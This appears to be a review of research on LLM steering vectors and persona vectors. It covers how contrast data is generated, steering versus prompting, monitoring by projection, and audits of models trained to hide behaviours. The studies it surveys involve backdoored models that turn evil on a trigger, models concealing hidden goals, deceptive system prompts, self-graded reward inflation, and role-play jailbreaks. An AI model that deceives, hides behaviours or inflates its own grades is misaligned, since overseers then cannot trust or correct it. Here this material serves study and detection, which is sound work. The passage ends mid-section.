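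The model's own descriptions suggest that some errors are systematic. Adila and colleagues grouped the descriptions from Llama 3.1 8B into clusters and printed the one at the centre of each. For maths and coding, one description sensibly has the good assistant explain the solution in steps, but another has it convince the user of its ethics and care for their safety. For writing, where the keyword was "creative", the good assistant should explain the importance of safety and ethical implications. One description of a malicious assistant has it demonstrate a commitment to protecting animals from harm. A description at the centre of a cluster probably represents several like it rather than a single slip, so a vector for creativity built from these answers may well contain some moralising.

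As the model generated more pairs, the reward for the helpful answers fell, the gap between helpful and harmful answers narrowed, and the answers became more alike. Adila and colleagues conclude that generating such data in bulk for methods like DPO would probably be counterproductive. The reason for the decline isn't obvious, since independent samples from the same model should have the same average quality however many there are. The later samples must have differed in some way, perhaps because they answered the same queries again or answered harder ones.

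Despite these problems, taking the label from the prompt remains common. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) has the target model answer each question under an aligned and a malicious system prompt, and fits a logistic regression to the results. In *Personalize Your LLM* (2025), a model reads a selection of a user's past texts, writes down what it infers about their preferences, and then generates preference pairs from these inferences. Unlike in AlignEZ, the model's guesses at least start from text the user wrote.

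### The SIMS loop

The good and bad answers in AlignEZ come from different prompts, so they can differ in all the ways the prompts do. SIMS avoids this by giving every answer the same prompt. Each round goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of questions from a dataset, ignoring any answers that come with them.
2. Have the current model write several answers to each.
3. Have a ranker compare the answers. Preferred ones go into the positive group and the others into the negative group.
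4. Run the model over both groups, record the activations, and learn functions that move activations from the negative group towards the positive one.
5. Start the next round with the model steered by these functions.

Zhu and colleagues learn the functions with an existing method, HPR, which finds a boundary between the two groups and reflects and rotates activations across it. A difference in means could replace HPR, but their results don't show how well that would work.

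Repeating the loop helps because later answers come from a steered model, so the ranker chooses among better candidates. Zhu and colleagues expect each round to improve the model under mild assumptions about the ranker's accuracy.

The main measure is AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4o compares the model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The raw win rate is the average probability that GPT-4o prefers the model's answer. The length-controlled win rate estimates what this would be if both answers were equally long, since judges tend to favour longer ones. Llama 3 8B's length-controlled win rate rose from 2.86 to 11.89 after one round, 13.16 after two and 20.06 after three, then levelled off. Steering with UltraFeedback's labels gave 18.36, which SIMS exceeded only after the third round.

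The first-round jump is less impressive than it looks, because the raw win rate only went from 3.35 to 4.00. To save computation, Zhu and colleagues cut all answers off at 128 tokens, roughly a hundred words, and an unfinished answer is likely to lose to a complete one. The length adjustment then has to estimate how these fragments would have fared at full length. They also report results with a limit of 2,048 tokens, which say more about ordinary use:

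| Llama 3 8B | Length-controlled, 128 tokens | Raw, 128 tokens | Length-controlled, 2,048 tokens | Raw, 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not steered | 2.86 | 3.35 | 20.63 | 21.80 |
| Steered with UltraFeedback labels | 18.36 | 5.12 | 22.86 | 22.05 |
| SIMS | 20.06 | 5.93 | 26.35 | 23.69 |
| SIMS-PR | 20.42 | 5.59 | 26.91 | 24.42 |

The 128-token figures for SIMS-PR, the variant in which the model does its own ranking, come from its best round, the fifth. With longer answers, SIMS adds about 6 points to the length-controlled rate and 2 to the raw rate. It still beats the labelled data by a modest margin.

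Zhu and colleagues also ran a control in which they assigned answers to the positive and negative groups at random, so the labels carried no information about quality. The length-controlled win rate still rose to 6.03, an increase about a third as large as the first-round gain. With a difference in means, random groups would give a vector close to zero, but HPR apparently changes the answers in some way that raises the win rate even when the labels are random. Any gain from SIMS should therefore be measured from 6.03 rather than 2.86, and the third round still does very well on that basis.

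On eight benchmarks with reference answers, including tests of reasoning, knowledge and truthfulness, SIMS raised the average score by 2.3 points, SIMS-PR by 2.8 and the labelled data by 1.9. These differences are small, but since the benchmarks don't rely on GPT-4o as a judge, the results are some evidence that a model's own answers can replace labelled ones without lowering performance.

Model size matters a lot. A 1-billion-parameter model reached a length-controlled win rate of only 0.92 with every version of SIMS. Its answers were short and repetitive, so even a perfect ranker would have had little to choose between.

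### Where the outside supervision comes in

The main version of SIMS relies on external supervision, although Zhu and colleagues describe SIMS as the first model-steering framework that works without any. It ranks answers with PairRM, a model with 0.4 billion parameters that reads two answers side by side and scores which is better. According to LLM-Blender's *Pairwise Reward Model for LLMs (PairRM)*, the developers trained it on six preference datasets, including hh-rlhf, votes from users of the Chatbot Arena website, and UltraFeedback, the dataset from which SIMS draws its questions. So Zhu and colleagues discard UltraFeedback's rankings but rank new answers with a model trained partly on them. It would be more accurate to call SIMS a way of reusing old labels on new answers, which is still valuable because nobody has to label anything new.

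The "annotated" baseline uses UltraFeedback's rankings, which came from GPT-4, although Zhu and colleagues attribute them to human annotators. Their main comparison is therefore between GPT-4's judgements of other models' answers and PairRM's judgements of the target model's own answers, with GPT-4o as the final judge. HelpSteer3's developers report that GPT-4 was 86.0% accurate as an annotator on RewardBench, a test for reward models, well behind the best reward models trained on good human data. Neither SIMS nor AlignEZ has yet been tested against careful human labels for the behaviour in question.

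SIMS may lead because its examples come from the model being steered. UltraFeedback's responses come from many other models, and their activations may differ along directions that matter little for Llama's own writing. If this is the main reason, SIMS's lead supports having the target model write the responses but doesn't show who should rank them.

### When the model does the ranking

SIMS-PR replaces PairRM with the target model itself. The model is given all its answers to a question and asked to rank "which responses would be preferred by humans". The top answer goes into the positive group and the bottom answer into the negative group. This comes much closer to meeting the claim of no outside supervision. The model's weights probably still reflect some human judgement, though, since Llama's ability to follow such a prompt suggests that it was the instruction-tuned version, which Meta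 had trained on human preferences.

With ten answers per question, SIMS-PR reaches a length-controlled win rate of 19.75, almost level with the 20.16 that SIMS reaches using PairRM. With two answers, SIMS-PR reaches only 6.83, while SIMS reaches 14.21. The SIMS-PR score is then hardly better than the 6.03 from random groups, although the two experiments may not have used the same number of questions.

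A simple model explains why more answers help a weak ranker. Suppose that the quality of the answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and that the ranker's scores have correlation $\rho$ with quality. The average difference in true quality between the answers it puts first and last is

$$\rho \times R_K$$

where $R_K$ is the expected gap between the highest and lowest of $K$ random draws. $R_2$ is 1.13 and $R_{10}$ is 3.08. A mediocre ranker with $\rho$ = 0.4 gets a gap of 1.23 from ten answers, slightly more than a perfect ranker gets from two.

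The same formula applies to anything else that influences the ranking. If the model's scores also correlate with length or a confident tone, its first and last choices out of ten will differ more in length or tone than its choices out of two. Sampling more answers strengthens the contrast in whatever the model prefers, including preferences that people would not share.

*Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) tested how well Qwen3-4B-Base, a small base model, can judge its own answers. After seeing a few examples, the model predicted the scores that an outside judge model would give its answers on five attributes. Its predictions scored 0.50 to 0.70 on a calibration measure across three benchmarks, well above guessing. So even a model without training for the task can partly anticipate a judge's scores. This supports the basic idea of SIMS-PR, though the scores it predicted again came from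 a model rather than from people.

Self-judging also works in reinforcement learning, where the judge's scores are the reward. *Grad2Reward* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model using either itself or a larger model as the judge. Across four benchmarks, judging itself was only marginally worse than using judges with up to 30 billion parameters. The target model's judgments may therefore be good enough for ordinary questions about quality, and any argument for an outside judge has to be based on kinds of error that these benchmarks don't detect.

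Self-preference is a known error of this sort. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that judges favour their own outputs even when they have a rubric to follow. The bias grows with output length on two of the paper's benchmarks. It is also stronger for outputs that the judge recognises as its own. In SIMS-PR the model wrote all the candidates, so the bias can't favour one author over another, but it could still favour the candidates most typical of the model's style. The steering functions would then make the model's responses more typical of that style, which GPT-4o might or might not rate as an improvement.

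A model that grades its own responses might learn to grade them generously. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) studies training in which a model's reward is the grade it gives itself. The model's best strategy is then to give full marks to anything, even nonsense, and grades did inflate in the experiments. SIMS-PR is less exposed to this because the model ranks responses against each other, so it can't put them all at the top, and it isn't rewarded for giving high grades. But the same model does the ranking in every round, so a quirk in its preferences can build up. Zhu and colleagues found that extra rounds stopped helping after the third or fourth, and they recommend stopping at three.

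Outside steering, there is stronger evidence that models can label their own data. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), a pretrained model first labels a whole dataset. The algorithm then repairs labels that contradict each other, for instance when A is labeled better than B and B better than A. It splits the data into parts, trains the model on all but one, uses the trained model to relabel the part left out, and repeats. The labels gradually become predictable from one another. According to *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), this method and several others have matched fine-tuning on ground-truth labels.

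This is a better comparison than AlignEZ or SIMS offers, because it is against real labels. It also suggests an easy improvement to SIMS-PR, which ranks each question's answers separately and doesn't check whether the rankings are consistent with each other. Such a check only helps if the most consistent set of labels is also the correct one. In mathematics it often will be, since wrong answers tend to contradict each other. But a model that consistently mistakes warmth for sycophancy could produce wrong labels that never contradict each other.

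## How well do these vectors steer and monitor behaviour?

Steering and monitoring use the same vector but need different evidence. Researchers test steering by adding the vector and scoring the resulting text, but to test monitoring they have to compare projections onto the vector with a separate measure of the model's behaviour. A vector can work for steering but not for monitoring. In the toy example, adding the tilted impoliteness vector made the model ruder, but projecting onto it gave the wrong result for a polite, apologetic reply.

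Another model nearly always assigns the scores, and the test questions often come from the same source as the questions that produced the vector. It is much less clear how far the results apply to other kinds of text.

### Steering compared with prompting

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviours. They made a vector for each behaviour from Llama 3.1 8B, using the usual five prompts per side and 20 questions. The prompting baseline was a short instruction telling the model who it is. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100, with a separate rubric for each behaviour.

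| Average trait score | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Archetypes, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

A fifth category, style and formatting, gave mixed results. Steering could produce double spacing but was often worse than prompting at producing capital letters.

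Bas and Novak conclude that a vector can change a model's manner but can't supply the knowledge a specific role needs. This is plausible, since a prompt that names Marie Curie lets the model retrieve information about her, and adding a fixed vector may not. But they steered only at layer 15, and they acknowledge that other layers might suit other behaviours better.

Hallucination was among the easiest behaviours to amplify, along with power seeking and sycophancy. Steering raised hallucination scores more than 60 points above prompting. The scale ends at 100, so the prompted score must have been below 40, and the gap is partly due to how badly prompting works here. Steering did worse than prompting on psychopathy, another behaviour in the misalignment category, and probably on others, since its average for the category was only 1.9 points above prompting's.

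Coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting, and relevance to the question averaged 44.0 with steering and about 80 with prompting. These averages cover all the trials, with steering strengths from 1 to 20, so it's hard to know how readable individual answers were, and some were probably far worse than the rest. An answer that wanders off topic and makes things up could score high for hallucination without resembling the confident fabrication that people worry about. Bas and Novak also warn that their judge may prefer caricatures to subtle, realistic examples of a trait.

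Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Dosing*, give a cleaner answer because they only count settings at which coherence averages at least 75. They made difference-in-means vectors with the persona-vector prompts and had GPT-4.1-mini score the answers. These are the best trait scores:

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinating | 57.3 | 98.7 | 97.2 |
| Sycophantic | 63.6 | 89.9 | 86.1 |
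| Evil | 4.7 | 3.3 | 21.2 |

Hallucination and sycophancy are therefore easy to amplify even in readable text. When Jin and colleagues chose the steering strength on ten questions and tested it on ten others, the average over the three traits changed by less than two points on every model. But all twenty questions came from the persona-vector test set, so this shows only that the vectors work on new questions of the same kind.

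The evil vectors hardly worked. Jin and colleagues also trained a small network on the models' own responses, and it produced evil scores of 43.0, 71.5 and 68.9. So the models can be coherently evil, at least by the judge's standard, and a single direction may be too crude to produce that behaviour. But the network was trained only on responses that scored 50 or more for the trait. The description of the vectors includes no such filter, so refusals to play an evil character may have made the vectors less effective.

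The successes probably don't depend on the choice of judge. Feng and colleagues had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google score the same steered answers, and trait scores rose steadily with steering strength under all three. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), a survey of 53 traits, uses gpt-oss-20b as both a target model and the judge, after checking it against GPT-4.1-mini on a third model's answers. However, all of these judges applied the same definitions.

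Braun found that behaviours whose contrasting examples separate more cleanly are easier to steer, but Bas and Novak found that separation did not predict steering across their 50 behaviours (a correlation of −0.045). The two results may not conflict, because Braun divided the gap between the two groups' averages by the groups' spread, while Bas and Novak used the gap alone, which can be large even when the groups overlap a lot.

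More examples helped. With a small dataset, a vector for a vegan persona worked best at low strength, while with more data it could be used at higher strength. This fits the way random errors average out, since four times as many examples let a user steer twice as hard with the same amount of noise. But steering harder also amplifies any misconception in the vector.

### From short questions to summaries and emails

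People usually want to steer a model on tasks other than answering the questions that produced the vector. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) tested this kind of use with 36 vectors for writing preferences, such as bullet points, sarcasm and rhyme. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the prompts, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B wrote the responses, and GPT-4.1-mini did the filtering.

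Some preferences were hard to bring out even on the original kind of question. Steering worked well in both models for bullet points, step-by-step structure and a formal or informal tone. Rhyme, screenplay format and conditional expressions were among the weakest. Subbiah and colleagues point out that the weak ones don't affect all parts of a text equally. Rhyme matters mostly at the ends of lines, so applying the same vector at every token is a clumsy way to produce it. That method suits formality better because formality shows in nearly every word.

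They then used the vectors on 125 summarisation tasks and 100 email-writing tasks. Many traits became weaker, especially in the summaries. Headers and second-person narration transferred badly in both models. But a few traits became stronger, including tweet style, which gained a lot.

The drop can't be attributed to the change of task alone, because the judge changed too. GPT-4.1-mini scored the original questions from 0 to 100, while GPT-4o scored the summaries and emails from −2 to 2. There is also a selection effect, because Subbiah and colleagues chose each vector's layer and strength by its score on five of the original questions and then reported results on the same kind of question. A setting that scored highest partly by luck will usually do worse on any new test. Likewise, a trait that scored low partly by bad luck will tend to improve, and tweet style had been among the ten weakest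 traits in both models. Having GPT-4o score fresh answers to the original kind of question would show how much of the drop remains.

Combining two vectors lowered the average trait score by 15.7 to 40.1 points, depending on the model and the method, even when the judge and the kind of question stayed the same.

Part of this loss comes straight from the formulas. One method adds

$$\frac{\alpha_1 v_1 + \alpha_2 v_2}{2}$$

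when both vectors act at the same layer, so each trait gets only half the strength that worked best for it alone. Another scales all the vectors to length 1 before averaging them. If four such vectors are perpendicular, each trait gets a quarter of the total push.

Keeping every vector at full strength avoids the dilution but damages the text. The two methods that did so had average coherence between 37 and 56. The best compromise was to average vectors of length 1 at layer 20, which kept coherence above 75 but lowered trait expression by 20 to 23 points. With four preferences, most methods left no sign of them in the summaries and emails. Subbiah and colleagues note that the overall strength may need retuning whenever someone adds a trait.

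### Steering open-ended answers without losing coherence

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster and colleagues use vectors to counteract a bad system prompt. In their honesty scenarios, the system prompt says that the model made a specific mistake in an earlier session, such as missing a security hole in a code review. It tells the model either to report the mistake truthfully or to deflect. The affected user then asks what happened.

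The honesty vector comes from Llama 3.3 70B's own honest and dishonest answers to 50 scenarios, and the test uses 112 others. A second vector, for compassion against dismissiveness, comes from answers to emotionally difficult messages. Herbster and colleagues find the directions by logistic regression, but on Llama they are nearly parallel to the difference in means, with an average cosine similarity of 0.94 for honesty and 0.99 for compassion.

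They compare three ways of using a direction. Suppose the boundary between dishonest and honest activations is at a projection of 2.5, and three tokens have projections of 1, 2.4 and 3.

- A **fixed push** of 3 moves them to 4, 5.4 and 6.
- **Steering to a target** of 4 moves the first two to 4 and leaves the third alone, because it is already on the honest side.
- **Mirroring** reflects the first two across the boundary, to 4 and 2.6, and again leaves the third alone.

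The judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored the answers from 0 to 100. For honesty, it also received a written statement of what the model should have disclosed. This makes the honesty test better than most, because the judge could check answers against a fact as well as a description of honesty.

| Llama 3.3 70B | Honesty | Compassion |
|---|---|---|
| Bad prompt, no steering | 24 | 25 |
| Bad prompt, fixed push | 75 | 78 |
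| Bad prompt, steering to a target | 77 | 75 |
| Bad prompt, mirroring | 62 | 71 |
| Good prompt, no steering | 93 | 81 |

Steering recovered most of the lost honesty and nearly all of the lost compassion, with coherence scores between 87 and 95. These scores don't reflect two side effects of the fixed push, which lowered results on all three general benchmarks and made the model repeat itself more in long conversations. Mirroring preserved the model's abilities best but recovered the least honesty.

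All these results come from steering every token, including those in the system prompt. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the response tokens, honesty reached just 38 to 42. Much of the effect therefore depends on changing how the model processes the prompt. The vector may work more by weakening the instruction to deflect than by making the writing honest. That would be fine for resisting a malicious prompt but less useful against dishonesty from another source.

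The results are also ambiguous because a vector for admitting mistakes could do as well on this test as a vector for honesty. In every scenario the model has made a mistake, so the honest answer is always to admit it. Scenarios in which the user wrongly accuses the model would distinguish the two vectors.

The tests on other kinds of prompt are more convincing. On MASK, an honesty benchmark that includes pressure to lie, Llama's score rose from 53.6% to 81.2% with steering to a target and to 75.5% with mirroring. In a version of the game Among Us, where impostors lie to the crew, steering the impostors towards honesty raised the crew's win rate from 49% to 95% with the first method and 80% with the second. The game's rules decide who wins, so the result doesn't depend on a judge's definition of honesty, but impostors would also lose more often if steering made them play badly. These gains,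 together with the losses on summaries that Subbiah and colleagues found, suggest that transfer depends heavily on the trait and the steering method.

### Predicting behaviour from a system prompt

Herbster and colleagues also found that steering to a target harmed Llama's general abilities because ordinary benchmark prompts had activations near or below the honesty boundary. A monitor with the same boundary would flag many harmless prompts as dishonest, even though adding the vector makes dishonest answers more honest.

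In *Neural Transparency*, Karny and colleagues use persona vectors to predict a chatbot's personality from its system prompt, before anyone talks to it. Their interface projects the activation at the prompt's last token onto vectors for eight traits and shows the results as a chart. The vectors come from Llama-3.2-3B's responses, but the interface applies them to system prompts.

To check the vectors, the researchers asked Claude Haiku for system prompts that would express each trait at levels from 1 to 5, with five prompts per level. They then fitted a straight line between the requested level and the projection, and measured the fit by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the projections that the line accounts for.

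| Traits | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Empathy, sociality, formality, funniness, toxicity | 0.73 to 0.90 |
| Sycophancy, encouraging | 0.56 to 0.57 |
| Hallucination | 0.34 |

Karny and colleagues suggest that hallucination is harder to elicit consistently than a trait like formality, and that refusals may have left fewer good examples of safety-related traits. The hallucination result is also imprecise because it comes from only 25 prompts. If the prompts were independent, its 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.06 to 0.63. The other figures are probably somewhat too high, since the researchers chose the layer that gave the best average $R^2$ in the same test.

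The more serious problem is that Claude Haiku wrote both the graded prompts and the contrasting prompts used to make the vectors. Suppose both sets of prompts target warmth instead of sycophancy. The positive prompts would then produce warm responses and a vector for warmth, and the level-5 prompts would be the warmest of the graded prompts. The projections would rise with the requested level, and $R^2$ would be high, even though the vector measured the wrong trait.

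A high $R^2$ shows that the vector can put Claude Haiku's descriptions of a trait roughly in the intended order, which pure noise would not do. A low $R^2$ is harder to interpret. The vector may be bad, or the graded prompts may be, since it isn't obvious how to tell a chatbot to hallucinate at level 3 out of 5. The test doesn't use the chatbot's behaviour in either case. Including it would require running the chatbot under each prompt, scoring its answers, and comparing those scores with the projections.

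The user study also treated the projections as correct without checking them against the chatbots' behaviour. Eighty people each designed a chatbot for emotional support and predicted its traits. Karny and colleagues report that the participants misjudged 11 of 15 traits, expecting more honesty and less sycophancy than the projections showed. The participants may have been too optimistic, but a sycophancy vector that also responds to warmth would give the same result, because people designing an emotional support chatbot are likely to ask for warmth. The researchers saved the conversations, so scoring them for these traits would help settle whether the predictions or the projections were more accurate.

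Seeing the chart raised people's trust in their chatbot from 5.13 to 5.60 on a seven-point scale. It didn't lead them to design noticeably different chatbots, or make them more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. If the projections are wrong, an interface like this could increase people's trust without making them safer.

The projections also varied with the length of the system prompt, which had nothing to do with the trait. Shorter prompts got more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning. Karny and colleagues suspect that averaging over more tokens added noise, but that explanation doesn't fit a score that uses only the last token.

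### Monitoring responses and training data

Projections of the model's responses are easier to check, because a judge can score the same text. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for a model fine-tuned to become evil when a trigger appears in the prompt. The projections on an evil vector and the trait scores both stayed near their usual level without the trigger, and rose together when it appeared. This is better evidence than a comparison with requested levels, but triggered and untriggered responses probably differ in many ways, and a vector for any of those differences might have tracked the change.

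The same paper compares role-play jailbreaks that succeeded with direct malicious requests that failed. The jailbreaks had much higher projections onto the vector. But the two groups differ both in the kind of prompt and in whether the attack worked, so it's unclear which difference the projections reflect. Failed jailbreaks that also used role-play would be a useful comparison.

A vector that scores perfectly on held-out examples may not be a useful monitor. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) tested eight persona vectors for Qwen3.6-27B that reached an AUROC of 1.0 on held-out examples, so every positive example scored above every negative one. It then used these vectors to compare two sets of training texts that teach a model the same false claims in different ways. One set came from a prompt that told the writing model to assert the claim and never qualify it, and training on that set made models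 misaligned.

Only the sycophancy vector clearly separated the two sets for every claim. The evil and callousness vectors were often wrong, each giving higher projections for the other set on three claims. The researchers caution that even the sycophancy result may reflect the compliant tone their prompt asked for rather than the misalignment the texts cause. These results fit Subbiah and colleagues' warning that monitoring may be unreliable on text unlike the examples used to build the vector.

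### Finding hidden behaviours

An auditor might use steering to make a model reveal something it is hiding. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests this on 56 models. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours and was trained not to confess it. For example, one model defers to users even when they are wrong, and another favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. An investigator agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, talks to each model and makes ten guesses about its behaviour. A language model then judges whether any guess is right.

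Before the main experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues tried out three kinds of steering vector on 12 of the models:

- **Persona vectors** for a pirate, a cartoonish villain, a Shakespearean speaker and a paranoid character, each from 50 contrasting pairs of prompts.
- **Honesty vectors** from a single pair of conversations that differ only in the last reply, one honest and one deceptive.
- **Prefill vectors** from a handful of questions, each with two openings for the model's response. One opening leads into a confession, while the other is a bland phrase such as "I'd be happy to help with that."

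Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether each steered answer gave strong evidence of the hidden behaviour. The persona vectors did worse than the other two kinds, and the researchers left them out of the main experiment. They give no figures for this comparison and no specific reason for the result.

The choice of characters is a likely explanation. Talking like a pirate has little to do with favouring Russia, whereas honesty and prefill vectors act directly on the concealment. The persona vectors also came from the last token alone, rather than the usual average over a response. The result is therefore weak evidence against persona vectors in general.

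In the main experiment, the investigator found the hidden behaviour in only 22.3% of runs with the honesty vectors, compared with 35.5% when it could only chat with the model. Sheshadri and colleagues offer three reasons why a tool that reveals evidence may still not help an investigator. The investigator may use the tool too little or use it badly, noisy output may distract it from better strategies, and it may see relevant evidence without working out what the behaviour is. Honesty steering distracted the investigator, because the steered models often confessed to misalignment they didn't have and the investigator followed these false leads.

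Herbster and colleagues did much better on some of the models from the same benchmark. Using their own honesty vector, with steering to a target or mirroring, they found the hidden behaviour about 80% to 90% of the time. They compare this with about 40% for the benchmark's honesty steering, though the figure is nearer 29% for one of the two groups of models in the revised *AuditBench* results. They changed both the examples and the way of steering, so it's unclear which made the difference.

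The honesty vector came from scenarios in which honesty always meant admitting something, which may be why it works so well on models that have something to admit. Running the same audit on models with no hidden behaviour would show how often the vector produces false confessions. A fairer test of persona vectors would apply a sycophancy vector to the model that defers to users, and then to models that don't.

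## How does a model's misconception get into the vector?

A sycophancy vector can make a model more sycophantic and still give misleading scores, because the examples used to build it may also differ in something besides sycophancy. The vector then combines both differences, in the same proportions as in the examples.

### The trait plus something else

Random slips average out over many pairs, but a systematic difference stays. Let $t$ be the direction of the trait as users mean it, and let $m$ be the direction of something the model wrongly adds when asked for the trait. Both have length 1. With enough pairs, the vector approaches

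$$v = a\,t + b\,m$$

where $a$ and $b$ are how much more $t$ and $m$ the positive responses contain than the negative ones, on average.

$b$ depends only on the average amount of $m$ in the responses. If half the positive responses contain four extra units of $m$ and half contain none, $b$ is 2, just as if every response contained two. So finding several responses without $m$ doesn't show that the vector is free of it.

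The negative responses matter just as much. If a model's idea of a frank reply is a curt one, $v$ includes the difference between warm and curt replies, even if the positive responses are no warmer than usual. *Sweep Less, Steer More* uses the model's own full responses on both sides, and its judge separates neutral responses from those that show the opposite behaviour, which a single cutoff at 50 would group together.

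A theorem that favours the difference in means doesn't help here. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, look for the single vector that best moves each negative activation to its positive partner, measured by the average squared error. If $d$ is the difference within a pair, then for any $v$,

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert d - v\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert d - \mathbb{E}d\rVert^2 + \lVert \mathbb{E}d - v\rVert^2$$

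The first term on the right doesn't depend on $v$, and the second is zero when $v$ is the mean difference. The mean difference is therefore the best constant shift towards the positive examples, including any errors they contain. Im and Li point out that the result depends on the dataset.

### A sycophancy vector that mostly measures praise

In an invented example, $t$ represents deferring to false claims and $m$ represents gushing praise. Each activation has two numbers, the amount of deference and the amount of praise, so $t$ = (1, 0) and $m$ = (0, 1). When asked for sycophancy, the model writes responses with one more unit of deference and two more of praise than the negative responses. The vector is therefore $v$ = (1, 2), and its cosine similarity with $t$ is $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.45, which is an angle of about 63 degrees.

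| Response to a false claim | Activation | Score on $v$ | After subtracting $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees, without praise | (1, 0) | 0.45 | (0, −2) |
| Corrects the claim, with praise | (0, 2) | 1.79 | (−1, 0) |
| Agrees, with praise | (1, 2) | 2.24 | (0, 0) |

The friendly correction scores four times as high as the quiet agreement. A monitor using this vector would wrongly flag a kind teacher and miss an adviser who calmly confirms a patient's mistaken belief about a drug.

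Subtracting $v$ works perfectly only on the response that contains deference and praise in the same proportion as the examples. The quiet agreement loses its deference but ends up at −2 for praise, so the model might become cold or harsh. The friendly correction loses its praise but ends up at −1 for deference, so the model might start disputing true claims too.

Some methods remove only the part of an activation that lies along $v$, instead of subtracting a fixed amount. Using such a method to reduce sycophancy would mostly reduce politeness. It changes (1, 0) to (0.8, −0.4), which leaves 80% of the deference, and (0, 2) to (−0.8, 0.4), which removes 80% of the praise.

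In a real model, $t$ and $m$ probably overlap. If their cosine similarity were 0.5, the similarity between $v$ and $t$ would improve to 0.76, but two units of praise alone would still score 1.89, compared with only 0.76 for one unit of deference alone.

Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, found something similar in a small Llama model that never recognised contradictions. Given that Alice is married to Bob, it accepted that Alice is married to Alice. They computed a steering vector as the mean difference between successes and failures, but success on these questions always coincided with the output "contradiction". The model got every contradiction question right when they steered only on those questions. But when they added the same vector on questions it had already answered with 99.6% accuracy, accuracy fell to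 40.4%, because the vector mostly promoted the word "contradiction", even when the statements didn't contradict each other.

The correct answers in that experiment were known, so the mistake came from something that accompanied them. (The result wasn't universal. A Qwen model improved from only 45.2% to 74.2% on the questions without contradictions.) When a model writes its own examples, the same arithmetic applies to anything it regularly associates with the trait.

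### Four ways the unwanted part gets in

Experiments provide evidence that unbalanced or narrow examples distort a vector, and that instructing a model to act out a trait gives a different vector from the trait as it occurs without instruction. Vague descriptions and judges that share the misconception may also contribute, but this is mostly inferred from related findings.

#### Vague descriptions

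A short description leaves what the trait looks like up to the model. For example, *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* used GPT-4o to sort a model's "evil" texts into four kinds that the psychologist Roy Baumeister distinguishes: harm as a means to an end, harm in response to a threat to one's self-image, harm in the name of an ideal, and harm for pleasure. Harm from threatened self-image or idealism was rare throughout training. We may therefore learn little from a vector made from such texts about a model that would hurt people for what it presents as a good cause.

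The paper attributes part of this pattern to the questions, so the description isn't the only cause. A direct test would be to make one vector from a vague description and another from a precise one, then compare them.

It may not matter much which model writes the contrasting prompts. Feng and colleagues had different models write them, including small open ones, and found that the resulting vectors steered Llama 3 8B about equally well. This could mean that the models' misconceptions are small, or that the models share them because they learned from much the same text.

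#### Narrow or exaggerated examples

The clearest case is in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026), where a language model writes contrasting prompts for an image generator. If the prompts contrast a young woman with an old man, for example, the vector for age also changes gender. The paper's remedy is to ask the language model for balanced pairs. This helps with confounds that someone has thought of, but *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* warns that imbalances in topic, style or length can remain even in a dataset designed to avoid them.

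Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, analysed difference-in-means vectors for unsafe responses, made from an existing labelled dataset. At one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the "unsafe" vector mostly represented cyberattacks. They also trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks vectors down into recurring components, and found that some components represented refusal. Refusal is nearly the opposite of what an unsafe vector should contain, but its presence makes sense if the unsafe responses were mostly about requests that models tend to refuse.

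Removing one refusal component at the earlier of the two layers tested raised one model's score on a benchmark of harmful compliance from 0.057 to 0.352. At the later layer, removal made little difference in either model.

The persona-vector pipeline uses the same questions for both sets of responses, which balances the topics of the questions but not the content of the answers. If every evil answer recommends theft, the vector can still mostly represent theft.

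The choice of examples affects the vector. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) compared several vectors for each trait, each made from a different pair of characters whom people had rated high and low on it. The paper reports a median correlation of 0.595 between vectors for the same trait and 0.003 between vectors for different traits. So vectors for the same trait have a lot in common, but one pair of characters is a poor substitute for another. Some of the difference is probably sampling noise. Averaging over many characters would reduce both the noise and each character's quirks, but would keep any misconception common to all of them.

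A model may also exaggerate the trait. When asked to be evil, it may write like a villain in a melodrama, and the vector would then include melodrama. The usual filter could make this worse, since a theatrical example is likely to get a high trait score and a subtle one may fall below the cutoff. This is plausible, but confirming it would require an experiment with subtle and theatrical examples of the same behaviour.

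#### Instructions to act out the trait

The positive examples in the persona-vector pipeline come from a model that has been told to deceive the user, not from one that deceives on its own initiative. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, measured how much this difference matters in Llama 3.1 70B.

Every scenario contained a fact and a question about it. In the instructed version, the system prompt told the model to be honest or to deceive. In the spontaneous version, the prompt only gave the model an incentive to deceive, and GPT-4.1-mini judged whether the model had deceived. Luikham then made difference-in-means vectors for two kinds of deception, fabricating facts and leaving them out.

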